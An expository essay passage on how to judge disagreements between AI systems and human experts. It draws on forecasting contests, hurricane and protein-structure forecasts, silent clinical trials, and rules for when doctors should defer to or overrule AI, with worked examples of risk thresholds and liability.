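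You can avoid this problem by using the probabilities to update the odds. If the AI gave 0.8 to something that happened and the experts gave 0.3, the odds that the AI's probabilities are right rather than the experts' go up by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Metaculus's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of this factor. On the 63 yes-or-no questions in spring, the bots averaged −2.51, for a total of about −158, so four months of forecasting changed the odds by a factor of e^1.58 ≈ 5 in favour of the Pros, which is fairly weak evidence.

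### The superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen, and the other half are generated automatically from data such as share prices.

The Forecasting Research Institute's post *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, also ranked above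 the superforecasters on the market questions.

But Cassi's system and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. ForecastBench adjusts for the difficulty of market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on later questions. This is a reasonable way to compare their general accuracy, but it doesn't show who would be right if they disagreed.

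Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that comparing AI with human forecasts from 2024 treats people as if they had not improved while AI did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Both sides also had the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's 100-point index for market questions, according to Dominus, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market's price on the due date. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they were given the earlier price and 51.5 when they weren't, and always forecasting 50% would score 50. So a high score can come mostly from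 the opinions of the market's traders.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer contest. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but regards such results as closer to exhibition matches than strict tests.

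Superforecasters and Pros are usually generalists, so these contests don't show how AI compares with specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored specialists and superforecasters on 38 questions they had answered in 2022, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. If the best AI systems match superforecasters, they may also match specialists on questions of this kind, but this inference is weak because the two comparisons involved different questions and different people.

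### Where the hurricane went

Hurricane forecasts allow a direct comparison between AI and specialists. The US National Hurricane Center regularly publishes where it expects a storm to be over the next few days, and anyone can later measure how far off the forecast was. In 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind began making competing forecasts.

The National Hurricane Center's review of that season found that its official track forecasts, which predict a storm's path, were generally better than those of most models, though DeepMind's were slightly better at short range. For Hurricane Melissa, slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, describe DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. The official forecasts for the storm were unusually good. Four days before landfall, the predicted track was off by only 11 nautical miles.

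In 2026 DeepMind had a clearer lead. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September DeepMind's track forecasts had been more accurate than the official forecasts and those of every other publicly available model, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana in October, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. The storm made landfall near Destin, in the Panhandle. One storm proves little, though, and the season's average errors are better evidence.

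The official forecasters began using DeepMind's model in 2025, so their forecasts are not independent of it. The comparison therefore shows how well they did when they could see the AI's forecast and chose to depart from it. In the 2026 season up to early September, their storm track forecasts would have been more accurate on average if they had copied DeepMind's. That average doesn't show how often departing from the model was a mistake. To measure that, someone would have to select the forecasts in which the two predicted positions were far apart, say by 100 miles, and count how often each was closer to the storm.

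The same record would not justify trusting every AI hurricane model, or trusting one model on every kind of forecast. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model also had smaller track errors than the official forecasts in 2025, but showed essentially no skill at predicting how strong storms would become.

### Proteins, surveys and patients

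Scientists can use the same method without waiting for a future event, as long as the right answer exists but the forecasters can't know it. Biologists have done this since 1994 in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Laboratories supply proteins whose three-dimensional structures they have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Research groups receive only each protein's sequence of building blocks and submit a predicted structure before a deadline. Assessors compare the predictions with the laboratories' results.

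In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, far ahead of the other groups. The organisers regard a score of around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Because the structures were unpublished, sceptics couldn't object that the AI had memorised them. However, most of its rivals were also computer programs, so CASP mainly compared ways of building programs rather than comparing an AI with what biologists would have concluded without one.

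Even in CASP, the laboratory result was not always final. The organisers gave AlphaFold's predictions to groups that were struggling to work out seven of the structures. Four succeeded using the predictions, and another group improved a structure it had already solved.

In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues tried something similar with survey experiments, which test, for example, whether a message changes people's opinions. They used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, which was at least as good as the human forecasters' predictions. For experiments with unpublished results, which couldn't have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90. But a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size, because it would still be 1 if every prediction were twice the real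 effect.

Hospitals can run a silent trial, recording an AI's outputs on live cases without showing them to the people who decide. In 2022 Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial of a model that predicted which babies with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. In earlier tests, the model had given a baby with an obstruction a higher score than one without it 90% of the time. In the silent trial, where its scores didn't affect any baby's treatment, it did so only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The new cases differed from the earlier ones in the babies' ages, the format of the images, and how often the obstruction was on the left or the right. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the figure rose to between 85% and 91% in two further silent trials.

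If the doctors also record their own probabilities, a silent trial can show who is right when they and the AI disagree. Neither side influences the other, and the AI's warnings can't change the patients' care. But doctors still decide who gets further tests, so outcomes can be missing, as in cancer screening, unless investigators follow up patients whom only the AI flagged.

Keeping the AI's output hidden also raises an ethical problem, because it may harm a patient whose doctors have missed a dangerous condition that the AI correctly detected. Investigators should therefore decide before the trial how long it will last and what results would make them stop it early.

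### Agreeing on what would change your mind

When the two sides can't wait for the event they disagree about, they can design a test together and agree beforehand what result would count against each of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method, which is called adversarial collaboration.

Suppose an AI predicts that a new malaria vaccine will still protect most children after five years, while specialists expect it to stop working within two. The specialists and the AI's developers might agree to measure the children's antibodies after one year. If the AI puts the probability of high antibody levels at 80% and the specialists put it at 20%, high levels will multiply the odds that the AI is right by four, and low levels will do the same for the specialists. If both sides say 60%, the measurement won't help decide who is right.

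The agreement must also specify the version of the AI and the wording of the question. Otherwise someone could rephrase the question after a failed prediction until the AI gave an answer that excused the failure.

Adversarial collaborations don't always end a dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness. The study had 256 participants, and supporters of the theories had agreed to the predictions in advance. The results contradicted some of each theory's predictions, but supporters of a theory can give up one part of it and keep the rest.

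Opponents may also fail to find a test that would change their minds much. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute described a collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer, but expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. This was still useful to know, because it meant people shouldn't expect the next few years to settle the dispute.

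### Who chooses the questions

Anyone who can choose the questions after learning the outcomes can make either side look good. Suppose an AI and the experts disagree about 100 questions and each side is right about 50. If the AI's developer publishes ten of the AI's wins and no losses, the 7/3 rule will give odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 that the AI is the better judge. Publishing the full list of questions before anyone knows the answers prevents this.

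The choice of questions can affect who wins, even when someone makes it honestly in advance. In spring 2026, the Metaculus bots were ahead of the Pros by 3.47 points on numerical questions but behind on yes-or-no questions. The samples are small, but a contest with more numerical questions might have had a different winner. ForecastBench's automatically generated questions may also favour AI, because a program can look up far more data than a person can.

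To fix this, the two sides can agree on a large pool of relevant questions and draw from it at random, as Metaculus did when it chose the Pros' questions from those it was about to give the bots. Or each side can propose half of the questions. If the dispute is about flu, the questions should be about flu, not elections.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose an AI gives a 0.8 probability that a river will burst its banks in spring, and engineers give 0.2. The city believes the AI and strengthens the banks, and there is no flood. The AI's Brier score for this forecast is 0.64, a poor score, even though its warning may have prevented a flood.

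To avoid penalising useful warnings, both sides can make two forecasts, one for what will happen if the city strengthens the banks and one for if it doesn't. Only one of these can be scored, so the record builds up more slowly. The comparison can also be unfair, because cities tend to strengthen the banks that are in most danger, just as doctors may give a drug mainly to the sickest patients. If many towns are at similar risk and there is only enough money for half of them, officials could choose those towns by lot to make the comparison fairer.

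An AI that is good at ordinary forecasts may be worse at these conditional ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found this when it tested AI systems about a year earlier. Researchers there are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like to see what would have happened otherwise. Decisions in real cities can't be replayed this way, but the test may at least show whether an AI can tell conditional questions from ordinary ones.

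### When the answer is decades away

If an AI and climate scientists disagree about sea levels in 2080, people will have to decide what to build before the answer is known. The obvious remedy is to score both sides on related questions that can be answered sooner, such as how much ice Greenland will lose in the next three years. The institute did this with the specialists and superforecasters who had forecast long-term risks in 2022, and by mid-2025 it could score their answers to 38 short-term questions.

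But a forecaster can be good at three-year questions and bad at 50-year ones. Assuming that a trend will continue often works over three years, but over 50 years the causes of the trend may change. ForecastBench can't yet show much about this because most of its resolved questions had the shortest time horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A better test would score questions separately at one month, one year and three years. If the AI's lead shrinks as the horizon gets longer, its one-month record is a poor reason to trust its predictions about 2080.

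A good forecasting record in one subject may not carry over to another subject either. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. An AI then solved one. One such surprise is compatible with good calibration, but a long run of surprises in the same direction is much harder to reconcile with it.

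### Records of models that no longer exist

Developers now replace AI models so quickly that a model's forecasting record may be out of date before it is long enough to show much about its accuracy. Metaculus's spring contest began in January 2026, the last questions were resolved in May, and the analysis appeared in September. By then, newer models were available than those the bots had used. Some makers had also updated their bots during the contest, as the rules allowed.

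Asking many short-term questions can produce a record sooner. ForecastBench gives a new system a provisional ranking once 225 of its data questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. The system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. This schedule is fast enough to keep up with new models, but it makes the record depend even more on short-term questions.

Another option is to test a new model on old questions, using only information from before the outcomes. But the model may have learned the answers in training, or may find them through a search tool that returns later pages. A hospital can avoid this by running the new version silently alongside the old one on the same patients. The old version's record is still relevant where their outputs agree, but where they differ, the hospital should collect new outcomes before letting the new version overrule anyone based on that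 record.

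## What should be done while the disagreement is open?

Doctors often have to act before anyone knows whether the AI or the specialists are right. Lange's four conditions can help them judge whether to believe the AI, but what they should do also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would cause.

Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram as normal but an AI flags it. Given the AI's record, she puts the chance of cancer at 4%, so she thinks the AI is probably wrong. Suppose missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. If the radiologist recalls 1,000 women like this one, 960 of the recalls will be unneeded. If she sends them all home, she will miss 40 cancers, which is as bad as 40 × 50 = 2,000 unneeded recalls. She should recall them, even though the AI is wrong about 96% of them.

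If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and *p* is the chance of cancer, recall is the better choice when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51 (about 2%). More generally, if a miss is *R* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(*R* + 1).

In the London screening study, 93 of the 2,400 AI flags that specialists dismissed turned out to be correct, or 3.9%, which is above the threshold. But only 41 of those cancers, or 1.7% of the dismissed flags, were found before the next screening round, which is below it. Whether the specialists should have accepted such flags therefore depends on how much the other 52 women would have gained from an earlier diagnosis.

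Acting on an AI's conclusion when it is wrong can also do more harm than waiting when it is right. Suppose an AI concludes that a growth in a patient's pancreas is cancer and recommends removing it, while the surgeons think it is harmless. An unneeded operation might be four times as bad as a few months' delay for a patient who needs surgery. The surgeons should then operate only if the chance of cancer is above 4/5, or 80%. Suppose that after considering the AI's conclusion, they put the chance at 70%. Operating on 100 such patients would mean 30 unneeded operations, which would do as much harm as 120 delays, while waiting would delay only 70 needed operations. The surgeons should therefore wait, even though they now think the AI is probably right.

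Patients can reasonably disagree about these ratios, and neither the AI's record nor the radiologist's shows which ratio a patient holds. A woman who finds recalls very distressing might consider a missed cancer only 20 times as bad as an unneeded recall. Her threshold would be 1/21, or 4.8%, so with a 4% chance of cancer she would do better to go home.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Philosophers and professional bodies have proposed simpler rules for clinicians. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a practitioner's duty to weigh evidence well requires her to adopt the verdict of a superior AI. Bjerring and Busch also worry that deferring in this way would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. They accept that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the AI, but she would have to justify the exception.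 Grote and Berens make a milder claim, that deferring can be reasonable when a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same patch of skin differently with similar confidence.

In the mammogram example, deferring leads to the right action but the wrong belief. A radiologist who adopted the AI's verdict would believe that a woman has cancer when the chance is 4%. The radiologist would recall the right women, but only because the AI's mistakes happen to be the kind that does little harm. In the pancreas example, deferring leads to the more harmful action. Bjerring and Busch could reply that the obligation they describe concerns only what to believe, but then it can't be a complete rule for what to do.

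Many guidelines instead require that people be able to overrule an AI. Pozzi and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2024 guidance and the Montreal Declaration, under which a person should make the final decision whenever someone's life or quality of life is at stake. In June 2026, the AMA adopted the principle that AI should assist doctors and not decide autonomously (Physicians Practice, 2026).

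Pozzi and colleagues object that these guidelines don't explain when overruling is appropriate. A radiologist who overruled every flag she thought was probably wrong would comply with them, and so would one who used the 2% threshold and overruled none of the 1,000 flags. The first radiologist would do more than twice as much harm. Overruling a computer can itself be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a worker overrode a computerised safety system. They found little documentation of similar incidents with medical AI, but the evidence on bail judges and radiologists suggests that experts often choose badly when to depart from an algorithm.

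Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a third rule, the rule of disagreement. If an autonomous diagnostic AI contradicts the physician in charge, the physician must get a second opinion from another physician. If the AI agrees with her, she needn't do anything more. They based the rule on the double reading of mammograms in Germany.

Their main reason is that two physicians can explain their views to each other and change their minds. An AI doesn't respond to a physician's reasons, so she can only side with it or against it. Kempt and Nagel compare this to consulting a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis but dies before explaining it. They think the first physician must not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right about responsibility,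 but the colleague's opinion is still evidence, and in the mammogram example such evidence could be enough to justify a recall.

How well the rule works depends on the second physician. Suppose she reviews the 1,000 flags, accepts 100 of them and sends the other 900 women home:

| Who decides about the 1,000 women | Unneeded recalls | Missed cancers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI every time | 960 | 0 | 960 |
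| Doctor overrules the AI whenever she thinks it is probably wrong | 0 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Second physician accepts 100 flags, 25 of them correct | 75 | 15 | 825 |
| Second physician accepts 100 flags, 20 of them correct | 80 | 20 | 1,080 |

If the second physician finds 25 of the 40 cancers, asking her is better than recalling everyone. The 900 women she clears then each have a 1.7% chance of cancer, so it is right to send them home. If she finds only 20, the women she clears each have a 2.2% chance and should still be recalled, even though two physicians now agree that nothing is wrong. After a second opinion, someone still has to compare the new estimate with the threshold.

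Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticise the rule for treating agreement as safe. An AI and a physician may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and the physician can't tell which because she can't follow the AI's reasoning. So she must justify relying on its agreement, just as she would have to justify rejecting it. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would require a second opinion in every case. Using AI would then slow diagnosis, which they consider a considerable reason to reject the rule.

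They are right that agreement can be mistaken, but that doesn't mean every case needs the same check. In the hospital system with the blood-clot software, Kempt and Nagel's rule would have required about 2,000 second opinions, and extending it to agreements would have required more than 60,000. Errors are usually much more common among disagreements, so it makes sense to check all of those and only a random sample of the agreements.

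Pozzi and colleagues add two practical objections. A patient with a clot in the lungs may come to harm while the hospital looks for another physician. The second physician may also recommend something neither the first physician nor the AI suggested, leaving three opinions to reconcile. Kempt and Nagel admit that their rule gives up some of AI's speed. They also make an exception for places without doctors, where they think a possibly mistaken diagnosis is better than no care.

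### When both recommendations could be right

Pozzi and colleagues argue that all three rules assume one side has the better claim to be followed. In their main case, the AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners for Dr. Parker's patient with the small clot, while Parker recommends only monitoring. They stipulate that the AI has been in clinical use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians do, so neither side can appeal to a better record.

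Some invented numbers show how both recommendations could be reasonable. Suppose Parker and the AI agree about the risks of each option for 100 patients like this one. The last three columns give the total harm for patients who weigh the two risks differently:

| Option | Dangerous clots | Major bleeds | A clot is five times as bad | Both are equally bad | A bleed is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
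| Full dose | 1 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| Short course | 2 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 11 |
| Monitoring only | 4 | 2 | 22 | 6 | 10 |

The full dose is best for a patient who mainly fears clots, and monitoring is best for one who mainly fears bleeding. A patient who considers them equally bad should take the short course, which neither Parker nor the AI originally recommended. A more accurate AI could improve the numbers in the first two columns, but someone would still have to ask the patient which of the last three columns applies. Parker's patient is afraid of bleeding, which deferring to the AI would ignore. Overruling the AI could mean that nobody considers the short course.

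Like Lange, they say neither side's opinion should replace the other evidence. The disagreement may prompt Parker to look again at a patient she thought was straightforward. It also gives her a duty to tell the patient about the clot, since she and the AI agree that it exists, and to explain why she is not treating it.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have one protocol for all disagreements. Their conclusion is convincing for treatment choices like Parker's, but a doctor on a night shift needs to know what to do if she can't reach anyone. A hospital could set a default for each kind of dispute, such as recalling a woman whenever her estimated chance of cancer is above 2%, and let doctors and patients depart from it if they give a reason.

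### The public dispute of 2026

In an August 2026 essay in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla, and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai, question whether doctors should be involved in such decisions at all. They argue that for the intellectual parts of medicine, AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports their forecast that such systems will probably be ready for some tasks, and maybe many, by 2030.

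Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies they cite:

- Physicians judged Google's AMIE system against other physicians in 159 simulated consultations. They rated how it took a medical history favourably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for the physicians.
- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
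- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Patients with standard care took more than 56.

The insulin trial is strong evidence about one narrow task. The diagnostic studies show that AI can reason well about cases, but doctors seldom work without colleagues or textbooks. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a BMJ journal, accepts that AI alone can do better on complex reasoning tasks than doctors who use AI, but says the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

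The JAMA essay bases its claim that doctors make an AI's results worse on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, and on a review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. These results are averages over the ways people happened to work with AI in the studies, so they don't rule out a better division of labour, such as consulting doctors only in the kinds of cases where their overrides have a good record.

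John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that some of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments, according to Landymore (2026) in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*. Whyte also cited a February study in which most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from chatbots. The physician Robert Wachter had made a similar point about an Oxford study, in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case than when it received a written clinical summary.

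In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, a post published by Wachter (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache, which a real patient would be unlikely to do. This criticism is fair, but AMIE's patients were actors, so its results don't show how well AI questions sick people either.

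Their better evidence is Zeltzer's study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then made their own. On average, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is evidence against the complaint that AI succeeds only with tidy written cases. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and a recommendation that is judged better doesn't always make the patient healthier.

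Whyte's criticism gives reasons to doubt that AI alone is better in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show that doctors with AI are better. More tests on real patients would help, but Medical Economics notes that liability, regulation and payment rules limit how far anyone can test AI alone in clinics. Both sides also have interests at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and Curai, and the AMA represents physicians.

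The argument intensified at the end of September, when the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI*). Six physician organisations then issued a joint statement on 1 October (American College of Physicians, 2026, *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence*). The signatories were the American College of Physicians, the AMA, the American College of Surgeons, and the organisations for family doctors, paediatricians, and obstetricians and gynaecologists.

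Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* that the statement, which named nobody, warned that such claims diminish physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. The groups emphasised that physicians ask questions, understand each patient's needs and take responsibility for the care they provide. These are reasons to keep physicians involved, but they aren't evidence about who is right when a physician and an AI disagree. The studies in the JAMA essay don't settle that either, since most of them compare overall performance.

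### Who answers for the harm

Kempt and Nagel write that, for most clinical purposes, legal responsibility stays with the physician in charge, even if someone else's opinion influenced her diagnosis. If an AI contradicts her, she therefore has to justify rejecting its output, but if she accepts it, she may be unable to explain her decision to the patient.

In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) suggest first checking whether either side has simply made an error. They describe three breast cancer patients. The first patient's physician has miscopied her previous treatments from the file. The second patient has no symptoms, but the AI has misread her images and reports late-stage cancer. In both cases, the hospital should correct the error and accept the other side's conclusion. The physician and the AI really disagree only about the third patient,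 whose images could support either conclusion. Kempt and colleagues think that as AI takes on more of the work, the physician may remain responsible for the outcome, while how much she is to blame for a wrong diagnosis changes. A physician who reasonably followed a well-tested system seems less blameworthy than one who didn't look at the file.

Courts may be less forgiving. Littrell quotes Richard Anderson, who heads a US malpractice insurer, as saying that a doctor who follows an AI against the standard of care has by definition violated that standard if the patient comes to harm. If the patient does well, there is no damage and no lawsuit. Suppose an AI contradicts the standard for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who follows it helps 80 patients but risks being sued by the other 20. If she keeps to the standard, 80 patients get the worse treatment, but she has not violated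 it. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to side with the consensus even when they think the AI is probably right.

Others want to reverse this incentive. At the event where Kennedy spoke, an OpenAI manager said it was already malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI. OpenAI helped sponsor the event and would benefit if courts agreed. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, but piecemeal. For now, according to Owens, who is liable for an AI's errors remains largely unaddressed. A hospital that asks its doctors to follow an AI should therefore say in advance whether it will take responsibility when they do.

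Under Article 14(4)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, as Pozzi and colleagues quote it, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This protects a doctor's ability to overrule the AI, but it doesn't require her to do so or specify when she should. A radiologist can be exercising human oversight whether she recalls all 1,000 women or none of them.

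A person who can overrule an AI also needs the time and information to do it well. If a doctor has 30 seconds per case and doesn't know how often the AI has been wrong about similar patients, her approval hardly protects the patient, though she may still be blamed for a mistake.

### Steps that leave other options open

Doctors often don't have to choose immediately between the AI's recommendation and their own. Pozzi and colleagues list several things doctors can do in the meantime, such as repeating a test, looking for new evidence, adjusting a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. These steps are most useful if they can show which recommendation is right before anyone does something irreversible.

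In the pancreas example, operating on 100 patients caused a total harm of 120 and waiting caused 70. Suppose a further test takes a week and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has cancer. If the surgeons operate only after a positive result, they will miss seven of the 70 cancers for a few months (a harm of 7) and perform three unneeded operations (a harm of 12). If the week's delay does each of the 70 patients with cancer a tenth as much harm as a delay of a few months, that adds 7. The total is 26, so testing first does much less harm than either side's original proposal.

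A test is worth doing only if some result would change the decision. If this test were right 60% of the time, a positive result would raise the chance of cancer from 70% to only about 78%, still below the 80% threshold, so the surgeons would wait whatever the result. A test is also more useful if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because a clot may kill the patient while doctors collect more evidence. Parker could decide now to start treatment if a second scan in a few days shows that the clot has grown, and monitor the patient closely until then. Or she could begin a short course of blood thinners and stop at the first sign of bleeding, although stopping the drug won't undo a serious haemorrhage.

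The same approach works when an AI contradicts a whole field. Suppose an AI concludes that a common drug damages the liver, while nearly all specialists think it is safe. If another drug works just as well, doctors lose little by switching, so even a small chance that the AI is right may justify the change. If there is no good alternative, they can keep prescribing the drug and test patients' livers every month while researchers investigate. Similarly, a city whose engineers reject an AI's warning about a bridge could keep lorries off it during a two-week inspection and let them return if inspectors find no damage.
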